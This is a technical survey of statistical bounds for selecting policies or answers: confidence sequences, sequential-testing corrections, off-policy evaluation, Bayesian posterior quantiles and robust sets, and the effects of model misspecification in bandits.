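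On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2 percent at a weight of 0, 76.0 percent at 0.4 and 81.0 percent at 0.8. The penalty is not a standard error, and no failure probability determines its weight. They expect a less reliable reward model to need a larger weight, but users can measure that reliability only with answers they already know to be right or wrong. Larger prediction networks matched the features more closely but led to worse selections, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

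Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the instruction for presenting the final result, which made it unlike the typical answers in training. A wrong answer in the usual format, with a mistake the language model often makes, would resemble those training answers and receive little penalty. If the reward model also overvalues that mistake, sampling more answers will not reveal the problem.

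Checking selected answers against the truth can reveal it. Suppose a developer tries four values of N on fresh questions and checks 500 selected answers for each. The remaining error is sampling noise, and the union bound over the four values gives 95 percent lower bounds 0.066 below the observed accuracies.

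## What changes when the data were collected adaptively or are checked repeatedly?

The developer's lower bounds hold only if the developer chose the sample size of 500 answers per setting before starting. If the developer instead keeps checking answers until one setting looks clearly best, the sample size depends on the results, and the same formula no longer gives a 95 percent guarantee. An algorithm that favors promising options causes a similar problem, because the number of times it tries an option depends on how well that option happened to do early on.

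### Repeated looks

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of the error from repeated testing in 1969. McPherson described the problem to a medical audience in a two-page note in 1974 (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). The error rates and corrected levels below come from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, and apply to two equally good treatments compared at evenly spaced points in a trial. The last column converts each corrected level into a penalty multiplier.

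| Looks at the data | Chance of a false difference, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 2.67 |

With 1,000 looks the uncorrected error rate is 53 percent, and with unlimited looks it reaches 100 percent. A union bound over five looks would set each test at the 1 percent level, with a multiplier of 2.58. The exact correction is smaller because successive looks use much of the same data.

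Pocock applied the correction to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the last one, tumors had shrunk in 53 percent of patients on one drug combination and 34 percent on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That is significant at the ordinary 5 percent level but not at the corrected level of 0.0158. In a survey of 40 cancer trials of the time, 33 investigators reported analyzing results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about early stopping had no rule for it.

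### Averages that keep their bad luck

Suppose an option succeeds half of the time, and an algorithm tries it a second time only if the first trial succeeds. The recorded average is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is biased downward because the algorithm collects more data that could lower it after a success, but none that could raise it after a failure.

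An ordinary interval around such an average can therefore lie entirely below the true mean more often than δ allows. Stopping after a success instead biases the average upward. If the algorithm tries the option again only after a failure, the expected average is 0.625. Upward bias is more dangerous for the LCB rule, which needs lower bounds that are not too high.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

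A confidence sequence deals with both problems. It provides an interval from L to U after every trial t, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define its guarantee as

P(L_t ≤ true mean ≤ U_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

A confidence sequence has the stated coverage probability for all t together, whereas an ordinary interval has it only for each t separately. With a confidence sequence, the user can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. The guarantee also holds for an option that an algorithm tries an unpredictable number of times, provided that each new reward has the same expected value whatever happened before. The option's average reward is still biased, but the interval around it has the stated coverage.

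Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, explain the construction as a betting game. To test whether the true mean could be v, imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets that rewards will tend to exceed v. Before each trial the skeptic chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/v, using only earlier results. A reward of X then multiplies the skeptic's wealth by

1 + λ(X − v).

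The limit on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative. If v is the true mean, X − v averages zero, so the expected wealth after the next trial equals the current wealth. A process with this property is called a martingale.

A nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ (Ville's inequality, 1939). To see why, suppose the martingale is the skeptic's wealth in a fair game and the skeptic quits on reaching 1/δ. Quitting cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 1/δ exceeded δ, the expected final wealth would exceed δ × 1/δ = 1, a contradiction.

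The last step inverts the test. The analyst runs a separate game on the same data for every possible mean v and keeps the values for which the wealth is below 1/δ. The wealth in the game for the true mean has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest value kept is a lower bound on the true mean at all times simultaneously.

For option B in the running example, which succeeded in 72 of 100 trials, suppose the skeptic stakes 0.54 every time, a suitable stake for a planned 100 trials. With two options and δ = 0.05 in total, the skeptic's wealth must reach 40 to rule out a value. The resulting lower bound is 0.589, slightly better than Hoeffding's 0.584, even though it allows for continuous checking.

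This bound does worse at other sample sizes. If B kept succeeding 72 percent of the time, the bound would reach only 0.650 after 1,000 trials, compared with 0.677 for Hoeffding's, and would never pass 0.656. A skeptic who lowers the stakes as data accumulate can avoid this limit, but the bound is then looser at 100 trials.

### What the extra width costs

Howard and colleagues also give a closed-form confidence sequence whose width shrinks to zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, it extends on each side of the average by

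0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t).

The table compares this with the two-sided Hoeffding width for one option and a single planned look, at δ = 0.05.

| Trials | One planned look | Every sample size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.065 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0211 | 1.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00136 | 0.00217 | 1.60 |

The ratio grows very slowly because t enters it only through ln ln(2t). Continuous checking with this formula requires roughly 2.2 to 2.6 times as much data for the same width. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only when simplicity is vital. Their numerically computed version is at most twice as wide as the ordinary large-sample interval across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

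These widths can change which option the rule selects in the running example. With the closed-form sequence, the lower bounds are 0.535 for A and 0.520 for B, so the rule selects A. With constant stakes suited to 1,000 trials of A and 100 of B, the bounds are about 0.56 and 0.589, so it selects B. Both methods are valid at every sample size, but they are tightest at different sample sizes, and the analyst has to decide where the bounds should be tightest before seeing the data.

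Linear models have had comparable bounds since 2011, when Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published a self-normalized bound, which scales the error by the amount of data collected in each direction. It remains valid when an algorithm chooses each feature vector after seeing earlier rewards, as long as the noise has mean zero given the past. With ten features, 10,000 observations, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier on √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is at most about 8.7 plus the length of the unknown parameter vector. For a fixed design checked once, a multiplier of about 4.3 is enough to cover all directions.

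### Evaluating a policy on another policy's data

A company may want to know how a new policy would perform before letting it make any decisions. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the behavior policy's records, often by importance sampling, which gives each record the weight

w = probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the behavior policy.

The average of w times the reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value. The denominator of w is the logging probability, which may change from one record to the next.

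The weights also remove the bias caused by dropping options. Suppose the algorithm in the earlier example makes its second trial with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The plain average then has an expected value of 0.40. The weighted estimate multiplies a second trial by 10 if it follows a failure and by 1.11 if it follows a success. Its expected value is exactly 0.50.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise with a model that predicts rewards. For each record it computes

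predicted reward under the new policy + w × (actual reward − predicted reward for the recorded action).

Suppose the new policy always takes an action whose reward is always 0.8, and the behavior policy takes it 10 percent of the time. The weighted reward is 8 in a tenth of the records and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If the model predicts 0.7 for this action, the doubly robust value is 1.7 in a tenth of the records and 0.7 in the rest. The average is still 0.8, but the standard deviation falls to 0.3. An inaccurate prediction can add noise but does not cause bias if the logging probabilities are correct.

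Karampatziakis and colleagues turn these estimates into confidence sequences by replacing X with w times the reward in the betting game. They assume that contexts and rewards are independent across records and that the behavior policy is fixed. Their main method also needs a known maximum weight. Because weights average 1, the skeptic can place a second bet on the weights themselves. In 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records each, coverage was close to the intended 95 percent with this second bet and higher than intended for a method without it.

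They also tested "gated deployment", in which a new policy stays out of use until its lower bound shows that it beats the current one. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, and the new policy's success rate was about 0.17 higher. At δ = 0.01, the confidence sequence needed 657 records to establish that the new policy was better. An ordinary comparison that ran both policies needed 440, but the untested policy made half of those decisions. If the new policy had been worse, gated deployment would have avoided the losses from trying it.

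*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allows the behavior policy to learn from earlier rewards. Rewards must still lie between 0 and 1, and past actions must not affect later contexts or rewards. The analyst doesn't need to know the largest weight.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also use doubly robust estimates, but they cap the model's prediction at k/w so that the value cannot fall below −k. Without the cap, a reward of 0 in the example above, where the model predicted 0.7, would give a value of 0.7 − 7 = −6.3. A skeptic who might face such a loss can stake very little. In the paper's simulations with easily predicted rewards, a larger k gave narrower bounds in large samples and wider ones in small samples.

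### Small and unknown logging probabilities

As an action's logging probability approaches zero, fewer records contain that action. Suppose a new policy always takes an action that succeeds half of the time. With 10,000 records, an approximate 95 percent interval from the weighted average extends 0.04 on each side if the action's logging probability is 0.1, 0.14 if it is 0.01 and 0.44 if it is 0.001. At 0.001, only about ten records contain the action.

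However, a few extreme weights need not make a bound too wide to be useful. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives most patients a one-in-five chance of receiving a new treatment, but gives a small high-risk group only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Most weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest is 1,000. A bound based on the largest weight would be very wide, so they base theirs on the observed variance instead.

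When an action's logging probability is zero, its weight is undefined and the records contain no evidence about it. Weighted methods therefore cannot use data from UCB algorithms, which choose one action with certainty in each round. They can use data from Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is best, if the analyst can compute those probabilities. A confidence sequence for a single action's mean needs no weights, so it can still use UCB data.

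The logging probabilities also have to be right. If the behavior policy took the 0.8-value action in 10 percent of cases but the log records a probability of 20 percent, every weight is half what it should be. The weighted average then tends toward 0.4 however many records there are. The doubly robust estimate tends toward 0.75, because the model's prediction was nearly right, but its interval no longer has guaranteed coverage.

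In observational studies, such as those based on hospital records, treatment probabilities are unknown and analysts have to estimate them. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that finite-sample guarantees are typically impossible for doubly robust estimation in such studies. It offers confidence sequences whose coverage is approximate and improves as the initial sample grows.

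### Stopping when one policy is clearly best

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these bounds to compare a finite list of policies on data collected by another policy. Each of the m policies gets a confidence sequence with failure probability δ/m, as in the usual union bound. At each time, the method discards every policy whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never discards the best policy.

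The analyst can stop when one policy's lower bound is above every other policy's upper bound. If the best policy leads the second-best by a gap g, and the weighted rewards do not become ever more variable, this takes a number of records of the order of

(ln m + ln ln(1/g)) / g².

Halving the gap therefore requires slightly more than four times as much data.

In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared this rule with a fixed sample size chosen to identify the best policy 90 percent of the time for an assumed gap. When the true gap was 25 percent larger than assumed, the rule's sample was about 20 percent smaller on average. When the gap was two to three times as large as assumed, the sample was about 60 to 80 percent smaller.

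The rule saves samples because the original plan underestimated the gap. The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a planner who knew that the gap was 25 percent larger would have needed only about 64 percent of the original sample, while the rule used 80 percent. The rule is most useful when nobody can predict the gap.

Molitor also reanalyzed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared eight ways of reducing the spread of misinformation. The method discarded video training and tips from the fact-checking organization AfricaCheck after about 1,000 users. It discarded one more intervention at about 4,000 and another at about 11,000, then the control condition at about 13,000. Three options remained at the end, so the stopping rule never identified a single best option.

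An analyst who only wants low regret can apply the LCB rule to these bounds at any time, and its certificate stays valid. These comparisons assume that the policies' values stay constant, which may not hold if users tire of an intervention.

### When the extra width is unnecessary

If a fixed policy collected the data and the analyst examines them once, at a sample size chosen in advance, an ordinary confidence interval has the right coverage. A confidence sequence would also be valid, but it would be less precise because it allows for repeated checks that the analyst doesn't make.

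*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) offers an intermediate option, with intervals that hold from an initial sample size up to a chosen multiple of it. The paper points out that a drug company usually cannot enroll tens of thousands of patients, so it does not need guarantees at those sample sizes. A multiple of 1 gives the ordinary large-sample interval, and larger multiples give wider intervals. The coverage is approximate and becomes accurate as the initial sample grows. If the data will be checked only a few times, at planned points, Pocock's correction is enough.

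An analyst who looks only once at adaptively collected data still has to account for how the algorithm chose its actions. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide intervals for this case, with stakes chosen for the planned sample size. But if the people who collected the data stopped because the results looked good, the sample size depended on the results, and an interval that assumes a fixed sample size can fail even if the analyst never saw the earlier results.

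## Should the bound come from a Bayesian posterior or a frequentist interval?

A confidence interval must be wider when the analyst looks at the data repeatedly, because its guarantee covers every data set the same procedure could have produced, including those that would have made the analyst stop earlier. Bayesian analysis conditions only on the observed data. It uses Bayes' rule to update a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about an unknown value before the data arrive, into a posterior. If the decision to stop depended only on the recorded data, the posterior is the same whether the analyst looked once or a hundred times.

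A posterior also supplies lower bounds. Given the data and the prior, the unknown value falls below the posterior's 5 percent quantile with probability 0.05. This quantile resembles a lower confidence bound with δ = 0.05, but as Petrik and Russell (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, a frequentist treats the true value as fixed and the data as random, while a Bayesian does the reverse. The frequentist bound therefore has to hold in at least 95 percent of data sets for every possible true value, whereas the posterior quantile holds with 95 percent probability for the observed data set, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

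### Where the two bounds agree and differ

Suppose an estimate is normally distributed around the true mean with a known standard error. With a flat prior, which treats all true means as equally plausible, the posterior is normal and centered on the estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. Its 5 percent quantile is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, which is also the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound.

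An informative prior makes the Bayesian and frequentist bounds differ. In the running example, option B averages 0.72 over 100 trials, with a standard error of at most 0.05. Suppose the analyst uses 0.05 and has a normal prior centered on 0.50, also with a standard deviation of 0.05. The posterior mean is an average of 0.50 and 0.72, each weighted by 1 over its squared standard deviation. The weights are equal here, so the posterior mean is 0.61. The posterior standard deviation is 0.05/√2, or 0.035, which puts the 5 percent quantile at 0.552, compared with a frequentist bound of 0.638.

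Anyone who accepts this prior should think there is a 78 percent chance that 0.638 is too high. A frequentist can object that the posterior quantile is reliable only for some true means. It is too high in 1 percent of data sets if B's true mean is 0.50, but in 37 percent if the true mean is 0.40. The failure rate averages 5 percent over the prior, which gives true means of 0.40 or less a probability of only 2 percent.

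### Does a Bayesian need a quantile?

The next table applies the same prior to option A, which averaged 0.60 over 1,000 trials, with a standard error of at most 0.016.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist 95 percent bound | 0.574 | 0.638 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.591 | 0.610 | B |
| Posterior 5 percent quantile | 0.566 | 0.552 | A |

A user who follows standard Bayesian decision theory picks B. The theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, and if utility is proportional to reward, that is the option with the highest posterior mean. Choosing this way for each data set also gives the decision rule with the best average performance under the prior, which Manski calls a famous finding. Minimizing expected regret leads to the same choice, because the value of the best option is the same whichever option the user picks, as Petrik, Tennenholtz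 and Ghavamzadeh (2024) note in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*. Someone who picks A gives up 0.019 in expected reward per use, and B has a 69 percent chance of being the better option.

Someone might still use a quantile because they are averse to uncertainty about the model. If thousands of patients will receive B, they all share its unknown success rate, so a low rate hurts them together. Expected utility can account for this with a utility function that flattens as total successes increase. With a normal posterior and constant risk aversion, the resulting penalty is proportional to the posterior variance, and its size depends on the stakes. A quantile instead subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation, and δ determines the multiple. Justifying a quantile therefore requires a dislike of not knowing the success rate, in addition to a dislike of bad outcomes.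 Some people have that preference, but a quantile expresses it crudely because it ignores how bad the worst 5 percent of cases are.

Distrust of the prior is a weaker reason to use the quantile, since the quantile and the mean both depend on the same prior. A more direct remedy is to try several priors. If the prior's center could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, the lowest posterior mean is 0.582 for A and 0.560 for B, so the max-min rule picks A. Manski mentions this kind of rule for planners who can state only part of a prior. The rule penalizes B more because B has less data to outweigh the prior. The range of priors sets the amount of caution, so no δ is needed.

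The strongest reason is a duty to report a guarantee. Manski points out that researchers often see the data and publish inferences, while other people make the decisions. A low bound can lead them to collect more data or keep the existing policy. But a posterior quantile is a guarantee only for readers who share the prior, so a frequentist bound is more useful in a public report to readers who disagree about the prior. The duty also does not settle which option to recommend. An analyst could recommend B for its higher posterior mean and report 0.552 as its bound.

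### Low reward or high regret

Petrik and colleagues argue that maximizing a lower confidence bound is inherently the wrong approach when the goal is low Bayesian regret. They define this regret as the smallest number ε for which

P(value of the best option − value of the chosen policy ≤ ε, given the data) ≥ 1 − δ.

They argue that low uncertainty limits an option's upside as well as its downside, and that regret depends on both. Suppose one option is known to be worth 0.50, and ten others have independent posteriors with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With a penalty multiplier above 2, the LCB rule picks the known option. Its Bayesian regret at δ = 0.10 is 0.215, because one of the ten others is probably much better. Picking any one of the ten gives a regret of about 0.15.

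This is consistent with the LCB rule's regret guarantee, which is weak here because every option that could be best has a wide interval. Petrik and colleagues agree that an LCB rule is right for someone who wants the highest posterior quantile of reward, but they object to using it for a different goal.

Their alternative algorithm, BRMOB, minimizes an upper bound on the regret itself. For each rival option, it adds the rival's expected advantage over the chosen policy to a multiple of that advantage's posterior standard deviation. It then looks for the policy whose largest sum is smallest. The multiplier is at most √(2 ln(k/δ)) for k options, and further steps can tighten the bound by dividing δ unequally among the rivals.

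BRMOB may randomize between options as a hedge. Suppose two options have independent posteriors with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05. At δ = 0.10, always choosing one of them has a regret of 0.091, while choosing each half of the time has a regret of 0.058. Expected regret is 0.028 either way. The hedge works because regret is defined using the policy's average value, so it helps someone who will make the choice many times. Someone who chooses only once still faces the full regret of whichever option the coin flip picks.

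Petrik and colleagues tested BRMOB on simulated problems with 5 to 100 options, averaging 100 runs. It had much lower regret than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, a method based on 4,000 posterior samples, and an LCB method called FlatOPO. Its advantage was largest when the posterior was very uncertain. Choosing the highest posterior mean also did much better than FlatOPO, whose multiplier is √(5d ln(1/δ)) for d features. With 50 features and δ = 0.10, that multiplier is 24, compared with 1.28 for the 10 percent quantile of a normal distribution. The researchers also tried smaller multipliers, but FlatOPO did not beat the highest posterior mean with any of them.

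These results fit the theory, but the test favored BRMOB. The researchers scored every method by the regret measure BRMOB is designed to reduce, and they computed that regret from the same posterior the methods used. The experiments therefore show little about what happens when the prior is wrong.

### Selection and the prior

Frequentist bounds need a correction for the number of options because of the optimizer's curse. A Bayesian with a correct prior doesn't need this correction, because the posterior already uses all the data, and the data determine which option wins, so learning that an option won adds no information. Among all the cases with a given posterior mean, the true values average to that mean, whether or not the option won.

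This works only if the prior is right. Suppose 100 options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and every estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate averages 0.677, but the true value of that option averages 0.589. The same option wins under every prior in the table.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Winner's average posterior mean | Error |
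|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 (correct) | 0.589 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.642 | 0.053 too high |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.535 | 0.053 too low |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.639 | 0.050 too high |

With the prior in the second row, the winner's posterior 5 percent quantile is too high nearly 30 percent of the time. A very wide prior brings back the full selection bias because it leaves the estimates almost unchanged. An analyst who picks a flat prior to be neutral therefore loses the protection against that bias.

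A hierarchical prior also treats the center and spread of the true values as unknown and estimates them from all the options together. In this example, the variance of the 100 estimates is about 0.005. Subtracting the 0.0025 due to sampling noise leaves 0.0025 for the true values, giving the correct standard deviation of 0.05. The typical error in this estimate of the true values' variance is about 28 percent with 100 options, but with five it is larger than the variance itself. The simple shrinkage formula treats the estimated spread as exact. A full hierarchical model accounts for uncertainty about the spread, which usually widens the posteriors when there are few options. It still assumes that the options come from one population. If 99 are variants of one drug and the last is a new compound, data on the 99 may be of little use in estimating the new compound's effect.

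### The percentile criterion

In a sequential problem, the posterior covers the unknown transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. Every policy then has a posterior distribution of returns. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, propose a percentile criterion as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of the process. It looks for the policy with the highest y such that

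P(return of the policy ≥ y, given the data) ≥ 1 − δ.

This bounds the total return directly, so errors at different steps can partly cancel. Suppose the uncertainty about a return comes from 20 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their total has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the 5 percent quantile lies 0.74 below the mean. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations at every step instead would lower the estimate by 3.3.

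However, optimizing the criterion is NP-hard, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes, so no known method solves every large problem in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore often approximate the criterion by applying the max-min rule to an ambiguity set of transition probabilities.

### Smaller sets for the same guarantee

Petrik and Russell illustrate the sets with an action that led to state 1 three times, state 2 twice and state 3 five times. Suppose only state 3 has any value, the prior is uniform, and δ = 0.05. The table compares three sets, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities.

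| Ambiguity set | Lowest probability of the third state |
|---|---|
| Frequentist ball with radius √(2 ln(2³/δ)/n) | 0 |
| Smallest ball around the posterior mean with 95 percent posterior probability | about 0.17 |
| Set fitted to the value in question | 0.245 |

The frequentist ball has a radius of 1.01, which allows the third state's probability to fall by up to half that amount, enough to take it from 0.50 to zero. The second set is a credible region, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence set. Its guarantee holds for every way of valuing the three states, which is again more than the decision needs. For the values used here, it is enough to use the 5 percent posterior quantile of the third state's probability, which is 0.245.

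A Bayesian can narrow the guarantee like this because the analysis treats the data as fixed, which also fixes the values the algorithm computes from them. A frequentist bound has to allow for the values that other data sets would have produced. Most of the gain in this example comes from the narrower guarantee rather than the prior. If the analyst had assigned the values before seeing the data, the exact frequentist bound for 5 successes in 10 trials would be 0.222.

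In a full problem, the values depend on the policy, which depends on the ambiguity set. Petrik and Russell handle this circularity with the RSVF algorithm. It builds a set that is safe for an initial list of value functions, solves the max-min problem, and checks whether the set is also safe for the resulting value function. If not, it adds that function to the list and repeats. The loop may never finish, in which case the user can switch to credible regions for the states and actions that still fail.

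Petrik and Russell first tested the sets on a single action with five possible next states. RSVF's 95 percent bounds were too high about 5 percent of the time, as intended. The bounds from the frequentist balls and credible regions were never too high, so those sets were larger than necessary. In a similar inventory problem with an informative prior, credible regions gave much tighter bounds than the frequentist balls, and RSVF's were tighter still.

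RSVF also gave the tightest guaranteed bounds in two complete decision processes, a standard test called RiverSwim and a model of pest control. But it was still too cautious, since none of its bounds there were too high. One likely cause is that the sets let every state and action take its worst transition probabilities at the same time, which rules out the cancellation that the percentile criterion allows.

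### The most probable world models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar idea to an idealized agent in an environment that may depend on its whole history. The agent has a prior over a countable list of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. At every step it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected return over those models is highest. If β is 0.95, they call the agent 95 percent pessimistic.

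This differs from using a 5 percent quantile of return. Suppose one model has a posterior probability of 0.80, another has 0.04 and predicts disaster, and sixteen more have 0.01 each. The disaster model is the second most probable, so the agent plans for it. An agent using the 5 percent quantile would ignore it, because its probability is below 0.05.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. The agent is more likely to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's pessimistic estimate of what it can earn itself, and it always defers when that estimate is zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

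Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, within a chosen class of computational complexity. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c × w is the prior probability of a "trap" model, which matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Because both models predict the data equally well until the event, the evidence before it cannot rule out the trap. As long as the trap is among the models the agent considers, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent prefers another action or asks the mentor. The proof must also show that the true model's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far, which it does using the same martingale argument that supports confidence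 sequences.

The safety guaranteed by a given β therefore depends on the prior. If the trap model has a prior probability of one in a million, the theorem gives no guarantee at β = 0.95. Guaranteeing a 95 percent chance of never causing the event requires β = 0.99999995. Letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over can help, because the resulting posterior becomes the new prior and may give the true model a larger probability. β also does not measure how closely the agent copies the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between two actions and one gives more reward, the agent learns to favor that action at every β.

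Cohen and Hutter also say, informally, that a 99 percent pessimistic agent should act on a pattern if the evidence makes it more than 99 percent likely to be real. They suspect that people often miss such patterns, which would let the agent outperform a human mentor. The formal results require the agent's list of world models to include the true one, and exact computation is feasible only for very simple lists. The caution also applies to every unprecedented event in the class, including beneficial ones.

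### Posterior-based methods in 2026

Practical offline reinforcement learning replaces the full posterior with an ensemble of neural networks that predict what happens next. One approach ranks a policy's returns under N models and maximizes the k-th lowest, which approximates the k/N quantile. With ten models, the user can adjust the quantile only in steps of 10 percentage points. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a smoother version called PhyB.

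For each state and action, PhyB draws N models from a larger pool and keeps the k that predict the lowest future value. It then averages their predictions, with weights proportional to exp(−value/λ). If k is 3 and the lowest values are 4, 5 and 6, the average is 4.4 when λ is 1. It approaches 4 as λ shrinks and 5 as λ grows. A larger N makes the method more pessimistic and a larger k makes it less so, but none of the settings is a confidence level.

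Lin and colleagues describe the weighted distribution as a posterior, but its weights favor models that predict low value, whereas Bayes' rule would favor models that predict the recorded data well. The data affect the result when the networks are trained, and the reweighting then adds pessimism. The result does not have the probability interpretation of a posterior quantile.

They also bound how far PhyB's estimate can exceed the true return on average, assuming that the ensemble contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ. One term in the bound is

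2δγ²Rd/(1 − γ)³,

where γ is the discount factor on future rewards, R is the largest reward, and d measures how wrong the models can be when the true dynamics are missing. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and d = 0.1, this term is about 9,800, although the return itself cannot exceed 100. The guarantee is informative only if the ensemble is almost certain to contain the true dynamics, or very nearly does.

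The evidence for PhyB is therefore mainly empirical. Lin and colleagues used fixed settings and report state-of-the-art results on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated offline tasks, and on tasks with random transitions. If those settings also work on new data sets, users could avoid some of the retuning that ensemble penalties usually need. The method would still provide no certificate for the policy it selects.

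## What happens when the statistical model is wrong?

Like PhyB's error bound, other derived bounds depend on assumptions that may be false, such as that rewards are linear in known features or that the records measure the right thing. If an assumption fails, the estimate can have a bias, an error that does not shrink as data accumulates. A penalty derived from sampling theory shrinks toward zero with more data, so it eventually becomes smaller than the bias.

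Suppose a clinic estimates a treatment's success rate from the patients who return for a check-up. Patients who did badly return less often, so the recorded rate is 0.05 too high on average. Each result has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a 95 percent lower bound.

| Patients | Standard error | Bias, in standard errors | Actual coverage | Multiplier needed for 95 percent |
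|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 87% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 1.0 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3.2 | 6% | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 10 | almost 0% | 11.6 |

A smaller δ only delays the failure. For 95 percent coverage, the analyst would need a δ of about one in 1.3 million with 1,000 patients and about 10⁻³¹ with 10,000. Hoeffding's wider bound fails somewhat later, but its width also falls below 0.05 at about 600 patients.

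### Rewards that are only roughly linear

A small error in a regression model can cause a large error in its predictions. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies options whose rewards all lie within ε of some linear function of d known features. The regression predicts an option's reward as a weighted sum of the results for the options tried, so the departures of those results from the linear function can add up. Even with a nearly ideal selection of options to try, a prediction can be off by ε(1 + √(2d)), and choosing the option with the highest prediction can lose twice that much reward.

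With 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, the possible loss is 0.091, even without sampling noise. The learner needs to try at most about 7,700 options to achieve this loss, however many options there are. But for some sets of features, getting within 0.002 of the best option takes at least 18 trillion trials on average.

This amplification does not affect ordinary prediction, where the average squared error over cases like those in the data is on the order of d/n + ε². But choosing the option with the highest prediction tends to select one where the errors have added up.

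For a learner who keeps choosing for n rounds among k options, Lattimore and colleagues prove a total regret of the order of

√(dn ln k) + εn√d ln n.

Dividing by n gives the loss per round, in which the first term shrinks toward zero as n grows but the second does not. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives a threshold for ε of roughly 1/√d times the gap between the best option and the others. Above that threshold, the learner can lose the full gap in every round until the rounds outnumber the options. By then, a method that ignores the features does just as well.

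A single option that doesn't fit the linear model can make a linear bandit algorithm fail. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers algorithms that achieve the best possible regret on truly linear problems by rarely trying options that look bad under the linear model. If one of those neglected options is actually the best, the algorithm may keep missing it, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

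The harm from a wrong model depends on where its errors fall as well as how large they are. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, allow an error at each option proportional to how far that option falls below the best. They prove that the average loss per round of the standard, unmodified linear UCB algorithm still shrinks to zero under this condition. A crude model of bad options does little harm if the model is accurate near the best one, though to check this a user would need to know roughly where the best option is.

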